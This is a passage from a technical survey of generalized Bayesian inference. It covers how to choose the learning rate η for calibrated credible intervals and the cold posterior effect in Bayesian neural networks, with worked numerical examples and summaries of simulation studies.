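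With calibrated weights in this case, each extra error by one classifier multiplies the odds that it is the worse one by 12/10, or 1.2. The Gibbs formula multiplies them by e^η, so the two agree at η = log 1.2, about 0.18, which gives A 67% of the weight for its lead of four errors. If the true error rates were 5% and 15%, the right η would be log 3, about 1.1. The right η therefore depends on the true error rates, which nobody knows outside a simulation.

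### Why the width of a Gibbs posterior can be wrong

The usual test for a model with a numerical parameter is coverage. Researchers simulate many datasets from a known source, compute a 95% credible interval from each, and count how many of the intervals contain θ*, the parameter value with the lowest risk.

In large samples, the coverage for a single parameter depends on η and two other numbers. H is the curvature of the risk at θ*, meaning its second derivative. J is the variance, from one example to the next, of the slope of the loss at θ*. Near its minimum θ̂, the empirical risk is approximately r(θ̂) + H(θ − θ̂)²/2. Putting this into exp(−ηn r(θ)) gives a normal curve centred on θ̂, and with many examples the prior hardly matters, so

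posterior variance ≈ 1/(ηnH)

The posterior should reflect how much θ̂ itself varies from one dataset to another. At θ*, the average slope of the n losses is zero in expectation and has variance J/n. The slope of the empirical risk changes by H for each unit of θ, so a slope that is off by g moves the minimum by g/H. This gives

sampling variance ≈ J/(nH²)

The two variances are equal when η = H/J. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, then H = J and Bayes' rule gives the right width. For other losses, H/J need not equal 1 or the η that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound.

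Suppose we estimate a mean with the loss (y − θ)²/2 from 100 observations whose standard deviation is 2, so that H = 1 and J = 4. At η = 1 the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. More data would not help, because both variances shrink like 1/n. Using η = 1/4 gives 95% coverage. If the observations had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the interval at η = 1 would be twice as wide as necessary.

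### When Bayes' rule favours the wrong models

In the example of the mean, the interval has the wrong width but the right centre. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; journal version 2017) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that ordinary Bayesian updating can do worse. In their main simulation, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four covariates, plus noise. The candidate models use the first p covariates, with p ranging from 0 to 50, or to 100 in a second run, and all assume constant noise variance. About half of the simulated points break that assumption because their covariates and outcome are exactly zero, with no noise. The model with the right four coefficients still has the lowest risk.

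Bayes' rule performed excellently without the noise-free points. When they were included, it put most of its weight on models with far too many covariates and predicted badly, averaged over 30 runs. It was also overconfident, with a larger squared error than its posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 covariates than with 50.

This happens because Bayes' rule favors models whose average has low log-loss. The candidate models make the same prediction at the noise-free points and different predictions elsewhere, so averaging many complicated ones gives sharp predictions at those points and vague ones elsewhere. This resembles the data more closely than any single constant-noise model can. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The average has an excellent log-loss even though the regression lines in it are poor.

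Their remedy, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each η on a grid from 1 down to 1/256. At each example, it forms the posterior from the earlier examples and records the average log-loss on the new one of models drawn from that posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Because this score averages the losses of separate models, it doesn't reward a mixture for predicting better than its members. In a variant with polynomial curves and 100 points, SafeBayes selected an η of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. In the main simulation it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is expected when half the points carry almost no information.

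The evidence for SafeBayes in regression is experimental. Grünwald's 2012 theorem does not apply, because it requires a limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two models give to an outcome, and normal noise allows no such limit. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setting as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data behave like this. They also used ordinary Bayesian methods to learn the amount of regularisation from the same data, which in one of their settings is equivalent to learning η. This did not regularise nearly enough, which counts against one of the options Bissiri and colleagues offered, giving the weight its own prior. The experiments measured squared error and overconfidence, but not how often credible intervals contained the best coefficients.

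### Four rules for η, tested on the mean

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, did measure coverage, for SafeBayes and three other rules. (The journal version appeared in 2023.)

Holmes and Walker (2017) choose η so that a real observation moves the prior as far, on average, as an observation would under Bayes' rule if the model were correct. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the posterior to the distribution of a bootstrap estimate. For one parameter, they estimate H and J from the data and set η = H/J.

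Syring and Martin (2019) tune η directly for coverage. Their algorithm treats the dataset as if it were the whole population, so θ̂ stands in for the true value. It draws many new datasets from the original by sampling examples with replacement, computes a 95% credible region from each at the current η, and counts how many of these regions contain θ̂. It then lowers η if too few do, or raises it if too many do, and repeats until the share is close to 95%.

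The next table shows the results of these rules for the example of the mean, with a standard deviation of 2 and a large sample.

| Rule | η | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with an assumed standard deviation of 1 | 1 | 67% |
| SafeBayes, flat prior | 1 | 67% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.5 to 1, depending on the prior | 83% to 67% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 0.25 | 95% |
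| Syring and Martin | 0.25 | 95% |

SafeBayes fails here because, with a flat prior, η affects only the spread of the posterior and not its centre. Models drawn from a wider posterior have a higher average loss, so the score is always best at the largest η allowed, which is 1. The Holmes–Walker rule gives

η = √( (1 + c) / (4 + c) )

where c is the prior variance plus the squared distance between the prior mean and the true mean. Even at c = 0 this is 1/2, twice the value needed, and for a vague prior it approaches 1.

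Wu and Martin's simulation has the same structure, with normal data and a model that assumes the wrong variance. They drew 1,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes and degrees of misspecification. All four rules did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As the misspecification grew, coverage fell for SafeBayes and the Holmes–Walker rule but stayed at about 95% for the other two.

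### Several parameters and a single η

With several parameters, H and J become matrices. The posterior covariance is (ηnH)⁻¹, and the sampling covariance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance. A single η can make them equal only if J is a multiple of H.

*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) gives an example with two independent means, whose observations have variances 1 and 5, and half squared error as the loss. H is the identity matrix, and J has 1 and 5 on its diagonal. The correct η is 1 for the first mean and 0.2 for the second. For several parameters, the Lyddon rule is tr(HJ⁻¹H)/tr(H), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it gives 0.6. Onizuka chooses the η that makes the slope of the posterior's log-density as close as possible to that of the sampling distribution. One version of this rule is tr(H)/tr(J), which gives 1/3.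 In large samples, the 95% intervals have the following coverage.

| η | Mean with variance 1 | Mean with variance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (Lyddon and colleagues) | 98.9% | 74% |
| 1/3 (Onizuka) | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.2 | above 99.9% | 95% |

In the last row, the intervals for both means have adequate coverage, but the one for the first mean is more than twice as wide as it should be.

Wu and Martin tested the four rules on a regression with four coefficients, whose noise level depends on the first covariate. In the most uneven version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the 5% of examples with the highest values of that covariate, 0.1 for the middle 90%, and 0.01 for the rest. With mildly uneven noise, all four rules gave good coverage. In the more uneven versions, only Syring and Martin's bootstrap calibration kept the coverage of its 95% regions at the nominal level. Coverage under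 the other rules could be quite poor, especially with 100 examples. The errors of the posterior means hardly differed between rules, so the choice of η mainly affected the width of the regions. Heavy-tailed noise caused much less trouble than uneven noise.

Onizuka repeated the comparison over 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, without the bootstrap method. The paper prints the mildest of Wu and Martin's three noise patterns, but its results fit only the most uneven one. Under the printed pattern, Bayes' rule would correspond to an η of about 1.8 for Onizuka's loss. The most uneven pattern implies 8.5, close to the 8.7 that the paper reports for 1,000 examples. The table gives the coverage of 95% regions for all four coefficients together. Its last column shows a second version of Onizuka's rule, which minimises a KL divergence and uses the number of parameters as d.

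| Examples | Bayes' rule with estimated noise | Lyddon rule | tr(H)/tr(J) | d/tr(JH⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.1% | 45.3% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| 400 | 77.4% | 71.6% | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.1% | 78.6% | 92.2% | 92.0% |

With 100 examples, a rule meant to correct the posterior's width did far worse than Bayes' rule. It has to invert an estimate of J, and only about five of the 100 examples account for nearly all the noise. Its average η was 22 with 100 examples and 8.6 with 1,000. Onizuka proves that tr(H)/tr(J) is never larger than the Lyddon value, so in large samples it never gives a narrower posterior than the Lyddon value does. Coverage under the new rules falls slightly short of 95%, and for tr(H)/tr(J) it is no better with 1,000 examples than with 400. Coverage under Bayes' rule does not improve with more data either, as in the example of the mean.

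### Intervals under the 0-1 loss

Wu and Martin also included a case in which no learning rate can correct the model's error. Doctors sometimes need to know how much a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, must improve before patients tend to report that a treatment worked. One can estimate this cutoff by fitting a logistic regression and finding where the predicted probability crosses one-half. In the simulation, the true probability curve was a mixture of two bell-curve distributions rather than logistic. With strong misspecification, the intervals from all four learning-rate rules covered the true cutoff poorly, and even with mild misspecification, coverage fell as the sample grew. The fitted curve crosses one-half in the wrong place, so more data produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

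A Gibbs posterior can avoid the logistic curve by using the 0-1 loss for predicting each patient's report from the cutoff. The best θ under that loss is the true cutoff. With bootstrap calibration, the 95% intervals reached 95% coverage at every sample size. SafeBayes selected too large an η, and its intervals covered the true cutoff less than 95% of the time, sometimes far less. The other two rules need derivatives of the loss, which the 0-1 loss does not have.

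Bootstrap calibration also works for the classifiers when the 200 questions are resampled for A and B alone, with no shared errors. A 95% region leaves out A only if B holds more than 95% of the weight. At η = 0.43, that happens when B makes at least seven fewer errors than A, as it does in about 6% of resamples, so the regions contain A about 94% of the time. But at this η the original data give A 85% of the weight, while the correct weight for true error rates of 10% and 12% is 67%. Coverage can be right even when this weight is wrong because coverage is an average over datasets. With those error rates, the region shrinks to a single classifier in about 41% of datasets, and in about one in seven of those it contains only the worse classifier.

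Syring and Martin's method has other drawbacks. Wu and Martin point out that there is still no formal proof that it gives valid uncertainty. Onizuka notes that it depends on the chosen coverage level, so 50% and 95% regions for the same data may come from two different posteriors. It also has to recompute the posterior for every resampled dataset and every candidate η, which *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes as computationally demanding even in simple applications.

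### A faster bootstrap and one η per group

Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, removes most of that cost. The method does not resample examples but gives each one a random weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to n. It then reuses one set of draws from the posterior at a reference rate η₀. To imitate a reweighted dataset at another rate η, each draw θ counts in proportion to

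exp( −Σ (ηwᵢ − η₀) ℓᵢ(θ) )

If the new rate is so far from η₀ that a few draws dominate the total, the method generates a fresh set.

In a simulated regression for the 75th percentile of an outcome, with 100 examples, this took 1.1 seconds and Syring and Martin's algorithm took 53.5. Their 95% intervals covered the true coefficients 96.7% and 95.7% of the time, respectively, a difference well within the sampling error of 100 simulated datasets. On heart disease data from 462 people, this took 12 seconds and Syring and Martin's algorithm took about three hours. Both methods selected η = 0.25.

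When one model covers many groups, good average coverage can hide poor coverage in some of them. Sugasawa simulated 20 groups of 15 observations, with different shares of outliers. A fixed η of 4 gave 81% coverage overall, with 90% in the quarter of groups with the fewest outliers and 72% in the quarter with the most. One calibrated η for all groups gave 98% overall, which is more than necessary. Calibrating a separate η for each group and pulling it toward the common value gave 95.9% overall and 94% to 97% in every quarter, with shorter intervals than the common η. With several parameters, the method calibrates only the average coverage of their separate intervals. Sugasawa gives no formal guarantee for the η it selects.

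### Stretching the draws instead of tuning η

In *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, Tamano and Tomo (2025) transform the posterior draws instead of tuning η, because a single η cannot match a whole covariance matrix. They subtract the posterior mean from each draw, multiply by a matrix that turns the posterior covariance into the estimated sandwich covariance, and add the loss-minimising estimate. For the mean of data with standard deviation 2 and η = 1, this doubles each draw's distance from the centre. Tamano and Tomo prove that the transformed draws give the right coverage in large samples for any η in a fixed range, if the loss is smooth enough, the number of parameters is fixed, and H is invertible.

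The simulation used 200 datasets, each with 100 groups of five observations, 10% of them contaminated with large errors. The loss grows only linearly for large errors, so outliers count for less, and a penalty pulls the coefficient toward zero. The simulation tested 20 values of η between 0.01 and 100. Coverage of the uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% at the lowest η to 10.5% at the highest, while coverage of the corrected intervals stayed between 96.5% and 97.0%.

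The classical interval, computed from the estimate and its sandwich variance without a posterior, had 97.0% coverage and practically the same width. The corrected posterior therefore closely reproduces the classical answer. It is more convenient because a set of draws yields intervals for any smooth function of the parameters without further derivatives. The transformed distribution is generally no longer the Gibbs posterior that minimises the PAC-Bayes bound, although the bound remains valid for it, as for any posterior. The correction does not apply to the four classifiers, because there is no distance between A and B to stretch.

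### Learning η from held-out data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, accept that one cannot learn η by giving it a prior and updating on the same data. They set some data aside for calibration. For each candidate η, they compute the posterior from the training data and score it on the calibration data. One score is the joint probability of the whole calibration set, which for a large set rewards posterior density at θ*. The other is the product of the predictive probabilities of each calibration example, which rewards good prediction. Combining either score with a prior on η gives a posterior for η.

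The two scores can be best at very different values of η. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, now with 100 training observations and a flat prior, the model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Predictions of single observations are then best when the posterior variance of the mean is about 3, which makes up the difference. That requires η to be about 1/300, and the 95% interval for the mean then extends 3.4 to either side instead of the correct 0.39.

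The joint score is best when the posterior variance equals the squared error of the sample mean in that dataset. A sample mean that is off by 0.2 gives η = 0.25, while one that is off by 0.02 gives η = 25. The score fits the interval's width to the error in one dataset, which does not ensure that the interval covers θ* in 95% of datasets. Lee and colleagues then apply the chosen η to the training and calibration data combined. They support this with simulations, but for the mean, an η of 25 would make the combined interval ten times too narrow. Averaging over the posterior for η reduces the problem, because under the joint score that posterior stays spread out however large the calibration set is. Lee and colleagues compare methods by the probability each gives to new test data, which does not measure coverage.

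### Where simulated coverage may not carry over

Each simulation measures coverage of a particular target, which may not be the one the user wants. In Tamano and Tomo's study, the coefficient that generated the data was 2, but the penalty moved the minimiser of the penalised risk to 0.816, and the 97% coverage is for 0.816. The corrected intervals were about 0.19 wide, so they would almost never contain 2.

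The results also depend on the kind of noise simulated. In Onizuka's study with 400 examples, intervals from the Lyddon rule covered the truth 91.8% of the time under heavy-tailed noise and 71.6% under uneven noise. A test on heavy-tailed noise alone would have made the rule look reliable. For the prices of 88 houses in the Boston area, where the noise is known to be uneven, Onizuka's four rules gave η values from 0.545 (bootstrap calibration) to 1.2 (the Lyddon rule), so the widest intervals are about one and a half times as wide as the narrowest. The simulations support using the wider ones, but their coverage on the house prices can't be measured because the best coefficients are unknown and there is only one dataset.

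Calibration from the data cannot correct a wrong assumption about how the data arose. If 200 observations are 20 independent ones recorded ten times each, the sampling variance is ten times what the formula J/(nH²) gives. Resampling the 200 records one by one also treats them as independent, so the bootstrap would estimate 95% coverage for intervals that contain the truth about 46% of the time. Resampling whole sets of duplicates would fix this, but only if the user knows which records are duplicates.

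The large-sample argument also requires a single best θ at a clear minimum of the loss. The regressions in these studies have a few coefficients and meet this requirement. A neural network does not, because many settings of its weights give exactly the same predictions. H is therefore not invertible, and there is no unique θ* for a credible region to contain. In a network, coverage is meaningful only for quantities that all those settings share, such as its predictions.

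## Experiments on neural networks: which temperature predicts best

Experimenters usually judge a posterior over neural networks by how well it predicts. They draw several networks at one temperature T, average the probabilities the networks give each answer, and score the averages on examples not used in training. Then they repeat this at other temperatures and look for the best score.

The usual scores are accuracy, log-loss (also called cross-entropy) and expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that always gives each answer 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task has an ECE near zero.

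Researchers temper the posterior in two ways. Some raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T, which gives the Gibbs posterior with η = 1/T. Others temper the whole posterior, raising both the likelihood and the prior to that power, which turns a normal prior with variance v into one with variance vT. Tempering the whole posterior at T = 0.01 is therefore the same as tempering only the likelihood at T = 0.01 with a prior whose standard deviation is ten times smaller.

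### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tempered the whole posterior of two networks. One was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 50,000 photographs in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other was a small text network that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled with a form of stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which adds random noise to ordinary training so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at a minimum.

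At T = 1, which is Bayes' rule, the averaged image predictions were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Accuracy and log-loss improved a lot below T = 0.1, and the averaged predictions beat the SGD network even at T = 0.0001, which counts every photograph 10,000 times. On film reviews, accuracy was about 82% at T = 1, and the best temperatures were between 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the ECE on both tasks.

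This cold posterior effect was puzzling because Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average when the prior and likelihood are correct and the sampling is exact. Earlier papers had already used low temperatures with little comment, and Wenzel and colleagues traced one such case to a programming mistake.

### Data augmentation

For CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts each photograph every time the network processes it. The sampler then averages the log-likelihood over the altered versions, so each photograph still counts as one observation.

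In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the published code with and without augmentation. They also varied the normalisation layers, because batch normalisation makes the prediction for one example depend on the other examples in its batch.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log-loss at T = 1 | Log-loss at T = 0.1 |
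|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. The comparison covers only two temperatures, but Wenzel and colleagues had found something similar. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their accuracy was highest at T = 0.02, at 87.8% compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and the log-loss was practically the same.

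Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmentation in effect adds data, so a narrower posterior may be reasonable. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier concluded the opposite. They treated the random alteration as a hidden variable, which gives no reason to count a photograph more than once. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) later found that a narrower posterior can still predict better even when the model handles augmentation in a principled Bayesian way.

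Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because that experiment did not use it. But Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1 from the published code with its default settings. They also sampled the same network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a much more exact method that needs much more computation. Accuracy and log-loss were best at T = 1, while the ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures.

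### Curated labels

Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that the likelihood is wrong because people clean the datasets. Suppose two annotators label each photograph independently, and the dataset keeps only the photographs on which they agree. If each annotator says "cat" with probability 0.8, the photograph enters the dataset as a cat with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Each kept label therefore counts as two labels, so its weight should be η = 2, or T = 0.5. By the same reasoning, T = 0.1 requires ten annotators who all agree.

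Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior…*. Artificially curating data produced the effect, and its strength depended on how strict the curation was, but the effect did not appear in a real curated dataset. They also found that augmentation is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, and that a poor prior can produce it too. Curation is a possible cause, but there is little evidence that it is the main one in practice.

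### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their prior, a standard normal distribution for every weight. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph, which few people would believe about an image classifier. However, the effect remained for every prior variance they tried, and it grew with the depth and width of a simpler network. In the HMC experiments on film reviews, replacing the normal prior with a heavier-tailed logistic one raised accuracy only from 86.6% to 86.9%.

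*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied a case without data augmentation, using reinforcement learning networks that estimate the future reward of each action in simple video games. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game used to tune the settings at T = 1. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a Laplace prior, which has such tails, improved performance. But the prediction errors also failed statistical tests for the normal distribution that the likelihood assumes, so a wrong likelihood may cause part of the effect.

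Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, varied the prior and the inference method together. They used three image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and four priors: normal, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy. They trained without augmentation at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, with three random seeds per setting. Their seven inference methods were all cheap enough for practical use:

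- two mean-field variational methods, which give each weight its own independent normal distribution;
- the linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network;
- four particle methods, which train a group of networks together and push either their weights or their predictions apart.

For a given dataset and method, the accuracy curves for the four priors were nearly the same, but the inference method mattered much more than the prior. The mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and were the weakest even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results across the scores. Temperature had almost no effect on methods that push weights apart and a slight effect on those that push predictions apart. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD.

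With the data and the prior held fixed, the size of the cold-posterior effect depended on the inference method, so approximate inference must cause part of it. The evidence against poor priors as a cause is weaker, because Cheng and colleagues kept the scale of each prior fixed, and tempering the whole posterior makes some of the priors more alike. At T = 0.1, for example, a Cauchy prior becomes a Student-t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal. Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that heavy-tailed priors did reduce the effect when they sampled with a stochastic-gradient method, but they too found little sensitivity to the prior with mean-field inference. Cheng and colleagues also tested no temperatures above 1, so they could not show whether a warm posterior would predict best.

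### Inexact sampling

Wenzel and colleagues had tried to rule out sampling error as the cause of the cold posterior effect. On synthetic data drawn from the model itself, where T = 1 must be best on average, their sampler agreed with HMC and found no effect. On CIFAR-10, the effect appeared at every batch size from 32 to 256. They also estimated that infinitely many samples at T = 1 would reduce the log-loss from 0.358 to 0.341, too little to match the cold posteriors.

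Izmailov and colleagues checked the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues against HMC on a full-sized network. Their CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. At T = 1, without augmentation, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for 50 separately trained networks and 83.4% for one. One HMC run chose the same class as the other two combined on 94.0% of test photographs. The sampler agreed with HMC on 91.0% and reached 87.5% accuracy, so it was a reasonable approximation but measurably different. HMC may not be exact either, because some individual weights differed between runs, although the runs agreed well on predictions.

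A model with two weights makes the error of mean-field methods easier to see. Suppose the two input features nearly always rise and fall together, so the data determine the sum of the weights well and their difference poorly. If the posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the exact variance of the prediction is 1.05 for the input (1, 1), which resembles the training data, and 20 for the input (1, −1). The mean-field approximation ignores the correlation between the weights and gives 2 for both. Tempering the whole posterior at T = 0.53 corrects the variance for the first input but lowers the second to 1.05, further from the exact value of 20. A test set from the same source contains mostly inputs of the first kind, so the colder posterior can score better on it. Odgers and colleagues (2026) proved that this pattern occurs in linear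 regression and that tempering only the likelihood cannot correct the variance without changing the average prediction.

### Why wide variational networks need low temperatures

In a network with a hidden layer, mean-field inference can lose the average prediction too. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how much cooling restores it. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of M units and no nonlinearity, so it can only represent linear functions. They scale the prior so that its predictions have the same spread at any width, and they temper only the likelihood. The mean-field approximation ρ then minimises

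T × KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[ log-likelihood ]

Let w be the coefficients of the average prediction. Moving w away from zero raises the first term by at least T√(dM)‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With n examples, noise variance σ² and inputs scaled to be uncorrelated with unit average square, it improves the fit by at most (n/σ²)‖R‖‖w‖, where R holds the least-squares coefficients. If

T ≥ n‖R‖ / ( σ²√(dM) )

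the cost is at least as large as the gain, and the average prediction stays at zero, as if there were no data. At T = 1 with 200 examples, noise variance 1, ten inputs and ‖R‖ = 1, this happens once the network has 4,000 hidden units.

The threshold for the average prediction falls like 1/√M. The variance of the predictions responds only at much lower temperatures, of order 1/M, because the equations for the spread of each idle unit depend on the temperature only through the product MT. The next table gives the limits for very wide networks in the paper's simulation, which has 40 examples and two inputs.

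| Temperature as the width M grows | Average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior at T = 1 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Falls more slowly than 1/√M | 0 | 0.50 (prior) |
| Falls like 1/√M, best constant | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Falls faster than 1/√M but more slowly than 1/M | 2.05 (least squares) | 0.50 |
| Falls like 1/M, best constant | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Falls faster than 1/M | 2.05 | 0 |

In the simulation, networks with up to 268 million hidden units approached these limits, though slowly when the temperature fell almost exactly like 1/M.

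This result supports inexact inference as an explanation, because the approximation needs cooling even though the target is the exact posterior at T = 1. It also shows that no temperature schedule of this form recovers both the average prediction and its variance. The proof covers only linear networks and the best possible mean-field solution, which training may not find. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open what happens when the prior is tempered too, as in the experiments of Wenzel and Cheng.

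### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a condition that applies whatever the cause: a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if Bayes' posterior underfits. A short calculation for likelihood tempering makes this plausible. If L(θ) is the summed training loss of a model, the average of L under the Gibbs posterior changes with η at the rate

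d E_ρ[L] / dη = −Var_ρ(L)

Cooling therefore never raises the average training loss. If it also improves predictions on new data, Bayes' posterior underfitted the data. Underfitting alone does not identify the cause, which could be a poor prior, data augmentation or curated labels.

The same work shows that a cold posterior is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. Setting T = 0.5 squares the likelihood, so for a yes-or-no question the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 makes them a proper likelihood again, but this factor then has to go into the prior. Wenzel and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the argument for leaving out the factor, which differs between models. It is 0.5 for a model that gives both answers probability 0.5. Over 100 training inputs, the new prior therefore favours the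 model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 by a factor of (0.82/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 10²¹. Choosing T = 0.5 thus amounts to a very strong belief that the labels contain little noise, and this belief depends on the training inputs.

### Average loss and the loss of the average

PAC-Bayes theory suggests another reason why Bayes' rule may predict poorly. Germain and colleagues showed that Bayes' posterior minimises a bound on the average log-loss of single models drawn from it. But the experiments measure the log-loss of the models' averaged prediction, which is never higher than this average and can be much lower.

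Suppose two models give opposite answers to each of 200 yes-or-no questions, and each assigns 90% probability to its own answer. Model A is right on 102 questions and model B on the other 98. A right answer has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.105, and a wrong one −log 0.1 = 2.303. If the models have equal weights, a single model drawn at random has an average loss of 1.204. Averaging their predictions always gives 50%, for a loss of log 2 = 0.693. The difference of 0.511 is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that it is never negative.

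With equal prior weights, Bayes' rule gives A odds of 6,561 (9⁴) to 1, and the averaged prediction has a log-loss of 1.18. At T = 10, A has 71% of the weight and the loss falls to 0.74. The weighted average of A's and B's separate losses is lowest with all the weight on A, at 1.18, compared with 1.204 for an even split. Warming the posterior improves the averaged prediction in this example, so the Jensen gap does not by itself explain why cooling helps neural networks.

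Masegosa, in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019), starts from the same bound and tightens it with a sharper version of Jensen's inequality. The idea rests on the curvature of the logarithm. If no model gives the true answer a probability p above m, then

−log E_ρ[p] ≤ E_ρ[−log p] − Var_ρ(p) / (2m²)

The last term lowers the limit when the models disagree. With equal weights in the example, the variance of p is 0.16 and m is 0.9, so the limit falls from 1.204 to 1.105, closing about a fifth of the gap. The distributions that minimise such a bound are not Bayes' posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues report that these distributions can be shown to predict better when the model is misspecified, but do not think they fully explain the cold posterior effect.

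Morningstar and colleagues, in *PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020), bound the loss of a group of m models drawn from the posterior. The part that depends on the posterior is

−(1/n) Σᵢ E[ log( (1/m) Σⱼ p(xᵢ|θⱼ) ) ] + KL(ρ‖π)/(βn)

where xᵢ is an example, θ₁ to θₘ are the drawn models and β sets the weight of the data. With m = β = 1, the minimiser is Bayes' posterior. In the example with equal weights, the first term is 1.204 for m = 1 and 0.949 for m = 2, and it approaches 0.693 as m grows. The full bound also has a term that depends on the unknown source of the data, so it shows what to minimise but does not give a computable certificate.

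### Does PAC-Bayes predict the best temperature?

PAC-Bayes bounds contain a free λ, so they do not single out T = 1. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, tested whether this freedom explains the cold posterior effect. They approximated the posterior with a normal distribution of equal width in every direction, centred on a trained network, and found that the PAC-Bayes interpretation of the temperature captured the effect in both regression and classification. Their later paper, *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (2024), found that the coldest temperature was often the most accurate for realistic networks. When some randomness in the weights improved calibration, it reduced accuracy.

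A bound can follow the trend without being tight. When minimized over both the posterior and λ, Catoni's simple bound exceeds the empirical risk by exactly ηC²/4, where C is the range of the loss. For a ten-class problem, mixing 1% of uniform probability into each prediction limits the log-loss to about 6.9. If η is 1 or more, the bound is therefore at least 11.9, which is above the largest possible loss. So if the bound is minimized at a cold posterior for such a classifier, it is vacuous.

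### What the best temperature says about the posterior

The temperature that predicts best can differ from the one that gives calibrated uncertainty about parameters. Suppose a model with the correct noise level and a flat prior on the mean is fitted to 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. At T = 1, the 95% credible interval contains the true mean 95% of the time. At T = 0.25, the interval is half as wide and contains it 67% of the time. Yet the expected log-loss on new observations differs by only about 0.000014 between the two temperatures. With 10,000 test observations, the random error in that comparison is about 0.00005, so a typical experiment could not show which temperature was right. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that McLatchie and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, including a large sample, tempering does not affect predictive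 performance.

When the model is wrong, the best temperature for prediction can be far from the best one for coverage. In the earlier example of the mean, they were about 300 and 4, respectively.

The best temperature can also change with the test data. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at T = 1 correctly classified 70.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, while the separately trained networks it had beaten on clean photographs got 77.0% right. In a small network for handwritten digits, they found that T = 1 and T = 0.001 scored about the same on clean digits, but the colder posterior did much better on noisy digits and matched SGD there. The training data were the same in both tests, so the colder posterior's advantage came from the kind of test input, not from information in the training data about the weights.

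## Bounds computed for trained networks and language models

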